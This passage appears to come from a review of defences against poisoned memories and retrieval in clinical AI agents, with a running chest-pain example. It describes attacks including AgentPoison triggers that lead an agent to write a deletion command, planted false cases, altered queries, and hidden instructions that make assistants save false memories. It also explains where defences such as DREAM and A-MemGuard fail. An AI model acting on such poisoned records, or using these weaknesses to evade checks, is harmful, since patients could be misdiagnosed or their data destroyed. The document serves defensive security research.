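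Reviewing records can be worthwhile even if nobody attacks, since EHRAgent answered fewer questions correctly when it stored its mistakes along with its successes. *MemGuard* (2026) describes a system that keeps the results of such checks with each record and uses them when it saves, retrieves and archives memories. The system outperformed the strongest earlier memory method in all 16 combinations of language model and benchmark, but the benchmarks measure performance on ordinary software and web tasks, not resistance to attack. Human reviewers also miss false records, as two students did when they searched for M3Att's false reports.

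None of these controls helps when the attacker alters only the query, because the heart attack record in the chest-pain example is genuine and would pass them all.

### Scanning text before the agent saves anything

Agents that form memories from documents need an earlier check. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) hid instructions in documents to make an assistant save a false memory about its user. Without a defence, GPT-5.5 saved the memory for 99.8% of documents when the aim was to influence later conversations, and for 91.5% when the aim was a harmful action. The rates for Claude Sonnet 4.6 were 64.2% and 6.5%. In simulated healthcare tasks, agents with a false memory in their prompt acted on it in 27 of 54 runs.

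Warning the model about such instructions helped, but not reliably. For documents meant to influence conversations, an optimised warning lowered the rate for Kimi K2.6 from 95.0% to 6.2%, but it rose to 64.6% after the attackers adapted their text to the warning.

Results also depended on which model chose what to save. When a separate model chose without seeing the document, GPT-5.5's rate on the same kind of document fell from 99.8% to 75.0%. In a smaller test with six assistants, the false memory got through 24.3% of the time when Claude Haiku 4.5 chose and 63.8% when Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite did.

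Pulipaka and colleagues then tried using language models as scanners that read each document first and remove any hidden instructions. The best scanner, Gemma 4 26B, scored above 0.96 at locating them. The researchers also trained probes on the internal activity of the model that reads the document. The best single-layer probes had AUROCs of 93% to 99% across six models, and 125 training documents were enough to exceed 95%.

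Probes did not carry over easily to other models. After a simple alignment of two models' internal activity, a probe trained on one did no better than guessing on the other (AUROC 48–54%). A more careful alignment raised the AUROC to 74–85%. A hospital would do best to train a probe on its own model, which requires access to that model's internals.

The scanner and the probes detect text meant to make an assistant save something. A false clinical case need not contain such text, so the scanner may have nothing to remove. Scanning therefore suits letters, messages and web pages better than case records.

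### Detecting unusual embeddings

Some poisoned records will get past these controls, and others may already be in the store. A simple way to look for them is to check the length of each embedding, since a long embedding can make a planted text rank highly in a dot-product search.

Xian and colleagues tried this on the texts they made by appending false information to medical questions. With Contriever, embedding length identified over 95% of the planted texts, but with MedCPT and SPECTER it identified fewer than half. The planted texts differed in length from the genuine passages, and Contriever produces longer embeddings for longer texts. MedCPT showed no such pattern. Many systems scale all embeddings to length 1, which removes this signal.

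Their own detector measures how far a record lies from a trusted set of documents, called anchors, and takes into account the directions in which the anchors vary. With $\mu$ as the average anchor embedding and $S$ as the covariance matrix, which describes how the anchors vary around that average, the score of an embedding $x$ is

$$s(x)=(x-\mu)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma_\beta^{-1}\,(x-\mu),\qquad \Sigma_\beta=(1-\beta)S+\beta\,\frac{\operatorname{tr}(S)}{d}\,I$$

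This is a version of the Mahalanobis distance. Suppose the anchors typically vary by 0.30 in one direction and by only 0.05 in another. A record 0.20 from the average scores $(0.20/0.30)^2\approx 0.44$ if it differs along the first direction and $(0.20/0.05)^2=16$ if it differs along the second.

The formula for $\Sigma_\beta$ mixes in the same small amount of variance in all $d$ directions, because a covariance matrix estimated from too few anchors may be impossible to invert reliably. Detection fell from 99% to between 95% and 98% as $\beta$ rose from 0.001 to 0.2.

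The detector flags any record that scores higher than 95% of the anchors. It caught over 98% of the planted texts with MedCPT and SPECTER, and over 95% of those from PoisonedRAG, an earlier attack. But this threshold also flags 5% of the anchors. At that rate, it would flag about 15,000 of the 301,000 StatPearls passages for review. The rate could be higher for genuine records outside the anchor set, because the average and covariance were fitted to the anchors.

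A case store would also be a harder test for the detector. The genuine texts in these experiments were textbook passages, reference articles and abstracts, while every planted text began with a question. The detector may have reached its high detection rates largely by distinguishing questions from reference prose. It could not rely on that difference in a case store, where genuine and planted records all begin with a patient description or a past question.

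### Trust scores

A program can also screen records by their content. Sunil and colleagues gave each new memory of a health-record agent a trust score between 0 and 1. A language model assessed whether the code was safe and relevant, and other checks looked for wording typical of attacks and compared the agent's answer with the correct one. The program stored only high-scoring records. At retrieval, it lowered the scores of older records and excluded any that fell below a threshold.

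The test used 101 attack queries that tried to redirect one patient's identifier to another's. With GPT-4o-mini, the program scored 23 records for possible storage and rejected them all; the highest score was 0.4. The memory therefore stayed empty, and the agent had nothing to learn from.

With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 records, and 54 of the 82 were poisoned. Every accepted record scored 1.0 and every rejected one scored 0.40 or less, so any threshold between those values would have accepted the same records. No threshold could have separated the 54 poisoned records from the 28 harmless ones, because the language model was equally confident about both.

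Two features would cause further problems in a hospital. The comparison with correct answers requires a benchmark, because a working agent rarely has correct answers available. Lowering trust in records as they age also favours a new poisoned record over an old genuine one, and the only precedent for a rare disease may be ten years old. Sunil and colleagues suggest comparing claims with a database that users cannot change, which is more promising. For example, a hospital could use its patient register to check a record's claim that one patient's data has moved to another patient's number.

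### Comparing records with one another

A-MemGuard, a defence that a different group published in 2025, checks records when the agent uses them. As Liu and colleagues describe it, the language model reasons from each retrieved record separately. A-MemGuard then filters out records that lead to reasoning unlike the rest, and saves a lesson about each error for later use.

Comparing retrieved records works only if most of them are genuine. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* reports that A-MemGuard failed against an attack called FARMA, which floods the store with consistent forged records until they form the majority. The comparison also needs more than one record, so *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark of memory poisoning, uses an adapted version of A-MemGuard that skips the check when only one is retrieved.

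In medicine, the record that differs from the others may be the right one. If the search returns three heart attack cases and the old dissection case, the three will probably lead to similar reasoning, and A-MemGuard could then discard the dissection case, the only useful precedent.

### DREAM

DREAM, which Liu and colleagues developed, gives every record a weight between 0 and 1 and multiplies its cosine similarity by that weight. A suspicious record gradually loses weight and drops down the ranking, but stays in the store.

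To find suspicious records, the program adds a little random noise to each stored embedding. Let $v$ be the original embedding, $\tilde v$ the noisy one and $\bar v$ the average of all stored embeddings. With $s=\cos(\tilde v,v)$ and $m=\cos(\tilde v,\bar v)$, the record's score is

$$R=s+\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s-m)/0.05}}+e^{2(s-1)}$$

Liu and colleagues interpret the three terms as the record's stability, its ability to compete in the search, and the coherence of its meaning. The program treats a record as suspicious if $R$ is more than 0.8 standard deviations below the average. Each time this happens, the record's suspicion level $z$ rises, up to a maximum of 1. Otherwise $z$ halves. In the settings for EHRAgent, one step of forgetting multiplies the record's weight by

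$$e^{-\lambda},\qquad \lambda=0.4\,(1+10z)(1-u)$$

where $u$ measures how useful the record has been in past tasks. A fully suspicious record with no history of usefulness loses about 99% of its weight in one step. Records that pass the check and have proved useful regain weight.

The table shows percentages for AgentPoison against EHRAgent with GPT-5.4-mini and the DPR encoder.

| Database and measure | No defence | A-MemGuard | DREAM |
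|---|---|---|---|
| eICU, ASR-r | 100 | 74.87 | 2.14 |
| eICU, ASR-t | 100 | 65.24 | 2.14 |
| eICU, ACC | 70.83 | 73.85 | 85.03 |
| MIMIC-III, ASR-r | 100 | 29.09 | 0 |
| MIMIC-III, ASR-t | 100 | 12.12 | 0 |
| MIMIC-III, ACC | 54.55 | 53.94 | 62.34 |

A-MemGuard did much worse here than in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, which reports that it stopped over 95% of attacks. The survey also describes it differently, as a check before the agent saves a memory. DREAM worked against MINJA too, lowering the attack's success rate on eICU from 90.71% to 1.60%, compared with 14.44% for A-MemGuard. DREAM took less than half as long to run as A-MemGuard.

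### Does DREAM's score explain its results?

The results are impressive, but the formula does not explain them well. The third term is meant to measure coherence of meaning but, like the first, it depends only on $s$. Because $e^{2(s-1)}$ rises with $s$, both terms put the records in the same order. If they used the same noise, they would have to separate poisoned from genuine records equally well. Yet Liu and colleagues report that the two groups overlap heavily on the first term and differ much more clearly on the third.

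The value of $s$ in turn depends mainly on the length of the embedding. The noise has the same strength in every direction, and in a space with hundreds of dimensions it is almost always nearly at right angles to $v$. For an embedding of length $L$ with $d$ entries and noise of standard deviation $\sigma$,

$$s\approx\frac{L}{\sqrt{L^2+\sigma^2 d}}$$

With $\sigma=0.05$, the setting for EHRAgent, and 768 entries per embedding, $s$ is about 0.59 for an embedding of length 1 and 0.96 for one of length 5. If a system scales every embedding to length 1, $s$ is about 0.59 for all records, and its variation, typically only about 0.02, is random. The first and third terms therefore mostly test for short embeddings, and Xian and colleagues had already found length unreliable.

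Another problem is that the middle term makes unusual records look safer. Since $m$ is roughly $s\cos(v,\bar v)$, the difference $s-m$ is larger for records far from the average of the store, and a larger difference raises the score. AgentPoison places its poisoned cases away from the ordinary ones, which should help them pass. Liu and colleagues nevertheless found that poisoned records scored lower on this term. The poisoned records' embeddings may have been shorter, which would lower $s$ and therefore the term.

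Tests with parts of DREAM removed also gave puzzling results. On eICU, ASR-r was 3.74% with only the first term and 2.14% with only the middle term, but 81.82% with both. Raising the base forgetting rate from 0.6 to 0.7 increased ASR-r from 2.14% to 100%, but at 0.9 it was 2.14% again. A hospital could not choose safe settings from these results without testing them on its own store.

DREAM could also suppress good cases. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 21% of records fall below the threshold in each round, or roughly 150 in a memory of 700. In the chest-pain example, the dissection case has a similarity of 0.86 and the heart attack case 0.80. If the dissection case's weight fell below 0.93 and the heart attack case's weight stayed at 1, the heart attack case would rank first even if no one had attacked the system. The usefulness measure is meant to prevent such losses, but it requires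 data on which tasks succeeded.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew the method could design records that stay stable under noise. They did not test this, and argue that it would take a much stronger attacker than researchers currently assume. But AgentPoison's attacker already knows the encoder's weights. If the score mostly reflects embedding length, that attacker could choose triggers that produce longer embeddings, and the added length would not affect cosine similarity.

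### Filtering on the patient's record

A poisoned case does no harm unless the search returns it, so the hospital can also change how the search selects cases. For example, the search can filter cases by the patient's age, sex, pregnancy status or diagnosis codes before comparing embeddings. These details must come from the patient's structured record. If the program extracted them from the query, an attacker who altered a referral letter could alter the filter too.

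Suppose the chest-pain patient is a man of 58, the heart attack patient was a man of 61 and the ankle sprain patient was 19. An age filter removes the ankle sprain case, but the heart attack case passes the filters on age, sex and pregnancy. A filter on diagnosis codes could separate the heart attack case from the dissection case, but this patient has no confirmed diagnosis yet. If a doctor has provisionally entered the code for a heart attack, the filter removes the dissection case, which is what an attacker would want. Strict filters can also leave too few cases, and a pregnant patient with a dissection might have no match.

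Filters on age or complaint therefore mostly remove distant cases, which are already the hardest for an attacker to retrieve by altering the query. They should help more against triggers. AgentPoison needs only two poisoned cases to affect any query, but with a filter those cases must also match the patient. Ten age bands, two sexes and twenty types of complaint make 400 combinations, so an attacker would need 800 records to cover every patient, but still only two to target one kind of patient.

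A very narrow filter may even help this attacker, because fewer genuine cases remain to compete with the planted ones. Chang and colleagues found that planted texts did best where the genuine documents matched the query poorly. These predictions about filters come from reasoning about how the search works, so a hospital should test them with attacks on its own store.

### Combining word and vector search

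A hybrid search combines embedding similarity with word matching, usually BM25. Suppose an altered chest-pain query puts the heart attack case ahead of the dissection case, with an embedding similarity of 0.834 against 0.832. The dissection record still shares the word "tearing" with the query, so it might have a word-matching score of 0.9, against 0.6 for the heart attack record. The two scores then average 0.866 for the dissection and 0.717 for the heart attack, so the right case stays first. To succeed, the attacker would have to change which words the query shares with the two records, as well as the query's embedding.

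A planted case that copies the expected question matches its words as well as its embedding, so it can rank first in both the keyword and embedding searches. Triggers may work better in a hybrid search, because BM25 gives more weight to rare words. In a store of 702 records, a trigger word found only in the two poisoned cases has a weight of about 5.6 in a common version of BM25, compared with about 0.7 for a word found in half the records.

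Tests by Perçin and colleagues, which included biomedical questions, give some support for hybrid search. Embedding searches and BM25 had different weaknesses, so each could compensate for some of the other's mistakes, but the tests did not involve an attacker.

### Agreement between two encoders

A hospital could also search with two encoders and accept a case only if both return it. An alteration calculated for one encoder may make it rank the heart attack case first, while the other still ranks the dissection case first. With $k=1$, the searches then return different cases, and the agent can report that it found no reliable precedent. With $k=3$, both searches return all three cases in the example store, so the program would have to compare the rankings instead.

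How often this works depends on how well the attack transfers. The text that Garra and colleagues added to queries rarely worked on a second encoder unless it could include words related to the target. An attacker who knows both encoders could calculate a change that works on both, much as Medusa does with its surrogates.

Xian and colleagues' results allow a rough estimate of how often medical texts planted by copying questions would get past a search that requires two encoders to agree. In the textbook collection, planted texts containing invented personal details reached the top two for 95% of BioASQ questions with MedCPT and 62% with Contriever, so they would have got past both encoders for 57% to 62% of questions. For MedQA, whose questions are closest to patient histories, the rates were 98% and 100%, so requiring agreement would have stopped almost none of these texts.

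### Re-ranking and similarity cut-offs

In re-ranking, the search first collects perhaps 20 candidates, and a second model then compares the full text of each with the query. This model can connect details, such as tearing pain in the query and a torn aorta in the record. If an altered query moved the dissection case from first place to fifth, a good re-ranker could restore it, but not if the case fell outside the 20 candidates.

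A planted case that accurately describes a dissection should also rank highly after re-ranking, because the description matches the query. The treatment is false, but relevance to the query is weak evidence that a treatment was right. The re-ranker also receives the altered query, so an attacker who knows the model can try to manipulate its ranking too.

A similarity cut-off removes cases that match the query too poorly. In the chest-pain example, a cut-off of 0.5 removes the ankle sprain, which has a similarity of 0.30, but keeps the heart attack case. A cut-off of 0.83 would keep only the dissection case if the query is unaltered. But the smallest successful alteration brings the dissection and heart attack cases to almost the same similarity, about 0.83. With a slightly larger alteration, any cut-off that keeps the dissection case also keeps the heart attack case.

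Cut-offs are even less useful against copied questions. The genuine textbook passages that Contriever returned for medical questions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to those questions, so a cut-off low enough to keep them would also keep most planted texts.

### Poison that arrives through links

Some agents also follow links from the search results to other stored material. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested five memory systems, several of which do this. An agent carried out office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, and the researchers added malicious instructions to one piece of information that it read while doing so. They then measured how often the agent retrieved these instructions in later tasks and how often it did what the attacker wanted. The table shows percentages of later tasks, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the language model. For the last column,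 the researchers optimised the instructions for each memory system.

| Memory system | What the search supplies | Poison retrieved | Attacker's goal met | Goal met, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Notes and linked notes | 89.8 | 21.0 | 44.0 |
| Graphiti | Facts from a hybrid search with re-ranking | 33.4 | 7.8 | 9.3 |
| Letta | A permanent core memory and search results | 64.9 | 15.3 | 46.3 |
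| Mem0 | Facts from a hybrid search with a cut-off | 56.7 | 7.9 | 21.0 |
| Memora | Facts from a hybrid search, and linked records | 86.2 | 20.4 | 29.8 |

Hybrid search alone does not keep poison out, since Memora uses it and still retrieved the poison in most tasks. Graphiti did best, but its re-ranking may not be the reason. In one run that Yang and colleagues inspected, Graphiti had stored the malicious text word for word, but the short facts it returned did not include it. A case store could similarly return checked fields, such as the diagnosis and outcome, instead of whole documents.

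Ordinary memories also made the attack less effective. When the systems already held about 48 harmless conversations and the tasks came from several fields, the attacker achieved their goal in at most 5.3% of later tasks. But with Memora, the attack still succeeded at least once in 45% of runs.

Poisoned records can bypass the protections described above through links. In one Memora search, the first results were 12 facts, none of them poisoned, but the system then added seven records linked to those facts, one of which contained the poison. In a hospital, a harmless summary of the dissection case could similarly link to an altered letter. Filters, cut-offs and re-ranking that apply only to the first results would miss the letter, so the program has to check linked material too. *MAPLE-Guard* (2026) proposes a defence specifically against poisoned links between memories.

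Deleting the original poisoned record may not end the attack. In about 40% of the A-MEM tasks that retrieved poison, at least some of it came from entries the system had written or changed after the original attack. With optimised instructions, the share rose to about 63%. To remove all the poison, the hospital needs a record of which memories the agent derived from which sources.

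## Limiting what a wrong case can do

Some wrong cases will get past every check on the query and the store. How much harm they cause depends on how the language model uses them and what the hospital lets the agent do.

### How models treat bad evidence

In *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools*, Omar, Gorenshtien and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can tell an authentic clinical guideline from an altered one. They wrote 500 descriptions of emergency and hospital patients, each with a clinical question. For each question, they paired a guideline excerpt with a version containing one harmful change, such as a missing drug warning, a wrong dose or an invented citation. Each of 21 models received both versions in random order and had to choose the more trustworthy one.

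The models chose the altered version in 40.6% of the 10,500 trials, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The best model, DeepSeek Reasoner, was wrong 21.8% of the time.

The order of the two texts affected the models' choices more than whether a text had been altered. The models chose the authentic text 82.3% of the time when it came first but only 36.7% when it came second, a difference of about 46 percentage points. They chose an altered text 63.3% of the time when it came first, so altering the first text reduced its chance of selection by only 19 points. In 67.2% of the wrong choices, the model's explanation was that the two texts were equivalent, and in another 17.6% it was their order, for example that one text had been returned first.

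If an agent lists retrieved cases by similarity, a planted case that ranks first also benefits from models' bias towards the first position. An inexpensive precaution would be to run the model twice with the cases in opposite orders and flag any answer that changes.

The test was artificial because the models could not reject both texts or look anything up. Omar and colleagues also report that models most often missed a change when it removed a drug warning, but their breakdown by type of change adds up to 12,002 choices instead of 10,500, so the figures for each type are unreliable.

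*Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment with 27 general health questions and 22 COVID-19 questions about whether certain treatments work. When GPT-4.1 received one helpful and one misleading document, its accuracy was nearly the same whichever came first. These documents openly contradicted each other, whereas the guideline pairs differed in a single detail. Models may rely on document order mainly when they fail to detect a difference.

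The researchers also gave models one document at a time. The table shows the percentage of GPT-5's answers that were correct when the question was neutrally worded.

| Document | General health | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6 | 86.3 |
| Helpful web page | 98.7 | 94.8 |
| Harmful web page | 43.4 | 80.2 |
| Helpful page with its facts reversed | 37.1 | 82.9 |
| Text written to argue for the wrong answer | 2.6 | 31.1 |

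One persuasive false document was enough to make GPT-5 answer almost every question wrong, although it could answer most of them correctly unaided. It was misled less often about COVID-19, possibly because developers trained their models specifically against misinformation about the pandemic. If so, models may be easiest to mislead about rare diseases, where precedents are most useful to doctors.

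Amirshahi and colleagues found that helpful documents in the same prompt could preserve accuracy. This fits the earlier point that pushing the dissection case out of the results does more harm than adding a wrong case beside it. But AIP, the shared-template attack, still worked when most of the retrieved documents were genuine, perhaps because those documents did not contradict the attacker's recommendation.

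The wording of the question also affected GPT-4.1, whose accuracy on general health without any documents fell from 88.9% to 66.7% when the question presupposed the wrong answer. A referral letter that confidently names the wrong diagnosis could therefore mislead the language model as well as the search.

*MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026) gave 13 models medical questions along with at least one poisoned document, such as a false guideline update, and measured how harmful their answers were. Depending on the model, between 53.1% and 92.2% of answers were at least moderately harmful, and between 1.6% and 64.1% were seriously harmful. Medical training did not prevent this, and the four models with the highest rates of serious harm were all medical models.

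These rates may be too high because Lee and colleagues counted an answer as harmful whenever the language model judging it produced unusable output, which happened in 27% of judgments across the whole benchmark. The percentages are also consistent with a test of only 64 questions per model, so small differences could be due to chance.

Two simple defences against poisoned documents reduced serious harm with some models but increased it with MMed-Llama. Instructing the model to give its system instructions priority over retrieved text lowered the rate of serious harm from 26.6% to 10.9% for the larger MedGemma model, but raised it from 64.1% to 71.9% for MMed-Llama. Having a small language model neutralise any instructions in the documents lowered the rate from 53.1% to 42.2% for the larger Meditron model, but MMed-Llama's rate rose to 75.0%. A hospital would have to test such a defence with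 its own model.

### Answering from each case separately

When a model reads all the retrieved cases together, one false case can change how it interprets the others. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces RobustRAG, which prevents this. The language model answers from each passage separately, so a bad passage can affect only the answer drawn from it, and a program then combines the answers.

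The resulting guarantee is easiest to follow for multiple-choice questions, where the program takes a vote. Suppose the search returns $k$ cases, of which at most $b$ are bad. Let $n_1$ be the number of votes for the most popular answer among the clean cases and $n_2$ the number for the second most popular. The bad cases cannot change the winner if

$$n_1-n_2>b$$

With $k=5$ and $b=2$, three clean cases remain, and the result is guaranteed only if all three give the same answer. If all three indicate a dissection, that answer wins by at least three votes to two, whatever the planted records contain and however well the attacker knows the method. If one of the three indicates a heart attack, the two planted records can give that diagnosis a majority. If one gives no answer, the planted records can force a tie.

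Voting does not work directly on free text, because "aortic dissection" and "a tear in the aorta" would count as different answers. RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per answer and keeps the frequent ones. The model then writes a final answer from these keywords without the passages. The published settings for short answers were chosen for ten passages. With five answers, they would keep any keyword that appears in just one, so a planted word could get through. A hospital that retrieves five cases would have to raise the threshold to at least three so that two bad cases could not get a planted word through on their own.

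Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG on general questions with ten web passages, one of them bad. On multiple-choice questions, it answered 78–81% correctly without an attack, and the guarantee covered 69–71%. The guarantee covered only 26–38% of questions with short free-text answers. Actual attacks did less damage than the guarantee allows for. They succeeded on 37–97% of these questions without the defence and on at most 15% with it. When five of the ten passages were bad, the guarantee covered no questions.

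Chen and colleagues argue that this approach can hardly stop AgentPoison, because its trigger can ensure that every retrieved case is poisoned. Five poisoned cases would produce five matching wrong answers, and the vote would make the error look well supported. An attacker who had planted only two records would need three more to fill all five places.

Even two planted records could defeat the guarantee, because the trigger moves the query away from all the genuine cases. The three genuine cases that fill the remaining places may then have little to do with the patient and may lead to different answers. The vote could still prevent some harm. If the three genuine examples in EHRAgent's memory all lead to code that only reads data, they outvote two that lead to a deletion, even if none of the three answers the question.

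An altered query can defeat the vote without any planted records. If it retrieves five genuine heart attack cases, all five may support clot-dissolving drugs.

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) replaces the keyword count with a check for contradictions. The language model again answers from each passage separately, and a second model compares the answers in pairs. The program keeps the largest group of passages whose answers do not contradict one another, and the language model then answers from that group as a whole. These passages preserve more information than a list of keywords.

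With a perfect contradiction detector, this method removes all the bad passages as long as they make up less than half, so it could handle two out of five. For an imperfect detector, the theorem covers at most one bad passage in five, and only when the search returns enough passages. The detector used in the paper was about 91% accurate on an ordinary benchmark and 70% accurate on a deliberately difficult one.

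In one test, GPT-4o-mini used ten passages to answer questions about current events. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when one of the passages contained malicious instructions.

| Method | No attack | Attack in first passage | Attack in last passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 77 | 49 | 64 |
| RobustRAG | 71 | 68 | 70 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76 | 70 | 76 |

When two groups of passages are equally large, ReliabilityRAG keeps the one with the higher-ranked passages. This makes sense for web searches, because search engine developers have worked for decades to keep manipulated pages out of the top results. In a case store, an attacker designs the planted record to rank first, so the same rule would favour that record.

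*PRA-RAG* (2026) describes a method that draws several samples of three texts from the search results and combines them. Its default test poisons one of eight results (20%, rounded down). Like the main tests of the other two methods, this represents an occasional bad record among mostly good ones, not a query that retrieves only bad records.

### Screening the retrieved records

A program can also judge each record on its own before the agent uses it. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, built such a screen for office assistants that remember emails and calendar events. A language model removes a retrieved memory if it meets any of these criteria:

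- it is not directly relevant to the current request
- it contains instructions or rules of behaviour
- it comes from an untrusted outside source and makes claims that nobody can verify
- it contradicts trusted information

The screen can exempt instructions from a trusted source. A separate check covers what the agent saves, and the strictest version scores each new memory on seven points, including its source and its potential for harm.

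The researchers tested attacks through emails and calendar invitations on five memory systems and four language models. Without a defence, the agents saved about 98% of the malicious memories, and about 60% of the attacks changed the agent's behaviour. With the screen and the strictest saving check, attacks succeeded less than 12% of the time on average with three of the models and 20% with Llama 3.1 8B. With Llama, the saving check alone let through 77% of the malicious memories, so the screen probably stopped many of the attacks that got past the check. The combined defence had little effect on ordinary office tasks.

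Software that looks only for hidden commands would be much weaker, because a false patient case is a statement of fact. When Torres and colleagues used ChatGPT to detect hidden commands, it flagged 85% of the attacks written as orders but only 6% of those written as polite requests or statements of fact.

The four criteria would need changes for a clinical agent. EHRAgent's memory consists of worked examples that the agent is supposed to follow, so a strict ban on instructions could remove useful records. A false dissection case contains no instructions and is relevant to the chest-pain patient, so the screen would have to detect it by its source or by a contradiction with trusted records. The genuine heart attack case that an altered query retrieves could meet all four criteria, unless the language model noticed that tearing pain makes it a poor match. Torres and colleagues did not test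 the screen against attackers who knew about it.

### Limiting the agent's actions

EHRAgent only answers questions, so it does not need to change the database. If a hospital gives it a read-only account, the database will reject the deletion command that the AgentPoison attack is meant to trigger, whatever the retrieved cases lead the model to write. Unlike a screen, this protection does not depend on a language model's judgment.

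Read-only access would not prevent a misleading answer about treatment. It also would not stop the attack by Dong and colleagues that makes the agent look up the wrong patient, because that attack only reads data. A program could guard against this attack by comparing the patient number in the code with the one in the clinician's request and blocking the code if they differ.

*Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* (Patil, Karabacak and colleagues, 2026) recommends explicit limits on what an agent may do and which tools it may use, human approval at defined steps, and making important actions reversible. A hospital can restore deleted data from a backup, but it cannot undo bleeding caused by a clot-dissolving drug. An agent that drafts medication orders should therefore wait for a clinician's approval, even if it can carry out easily reversible tasks on its own.

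The command itself has to trigger the approval step, because a model can write a deletion command without first proposing it in its reasoning, as Llama 3 often did. Ordinary software should write the confirmation message and take the patient, drug and dose directly from the order, because a poisoned case could also influence a message written by the language model. Confirmations should probably be rare, because staff who have to approve every step may stop reading the messages.

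### Whether clinicians notice a wrong case

An agent can show the clinician the retrieved cases and their sources, but there is little evidence on how often this would expose an attack. Two students did poorly at finding M3Att's false reports even though they were looking for false text, which a busy doctor would not be doing.

Other evidence is less direct. Patil and colleagues cite a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning compared with conventional resources, and another in which it improved their decisions about managing patients. They conclude that a clinician working with a model can do worse than the model alone. They also cite a study of experienced doctors who had routinely used AI during colonoscopies. When these doctors later worked without it, their rate of finding adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, was 22.4%, down from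 28.4%. None of these studies tested whether doctors notice a bad precedent, but they are a reason not to depend on human review as a safeguard.

The model's stated confidence would not help the clinician much either. In the guideline experiment, it averaged 0.75 when the models were right and 0.65 when they were wrong.

The agent's display could help the doctor notice that a query has been altered. If the altered query retrieves the genuine heart attack case, the main warning sign is that the dissection case is missing. After a small alteration, the dissection case is probably just below the cut-off, so the agent could also show the next few cases whose diagnosis or treatment differs from those it used. It could also display the exact text it searched with, which would reveal any words the doctor did not write. This would not reveal an almost invisible change to an X-ray, but the doctor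 could still compare the image with the retrieved reports.

### What official rules require

According to Patil and colleagues, the US 21st Century Cures Act exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must not be intended to analyse medical images, signals or patterns, and a clinician must be able to independently review the basis for its recommendations.

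An agent that searches with an X-ray would therefore probably not qualify. One that searches with text might, and showing the retrieved cases would help it meet the second condition. But a clinician could review five genuine heart attack cases, find nothing wrong with any of them and still not learn that a manipulated search had missed the dissection.

The US Food and Drug Administration finalised guidance in 2025 that lets manufacturers specify in advance how they will change an AI device and validate the changes. According to Patil and colleagues, the guidance was written mainly for conventional machine learning and does not fully address generative systems. Case retrieval adds a difficulty, because any new record can change the agent's answers while the model stays the same.

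The European Union's AI Act classifies AI for diagnosis, treatment recommendations and triage as high-risk. The National Law Review reports in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (July 2026) that an amendment postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, whereas Patil and colleagues describe the Act's obligations as phasing in from 2026. The World Health Organization has issued guidance on the ethics and governance of large multimodal models in health.

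Patil and colleagues report that none of these rules sets specific requirements for retrieval. They recommend that hospitals check the origin of retrieved content, test whether the system selects and interprets sources correctly, and revalidate the system when the retrieval database changes. An agent that saves a record after every task changes its database constantly, so a hospital could hold new records back, add them in batches and test each batch with a fixed set of ordinary and deliberately altered queries.
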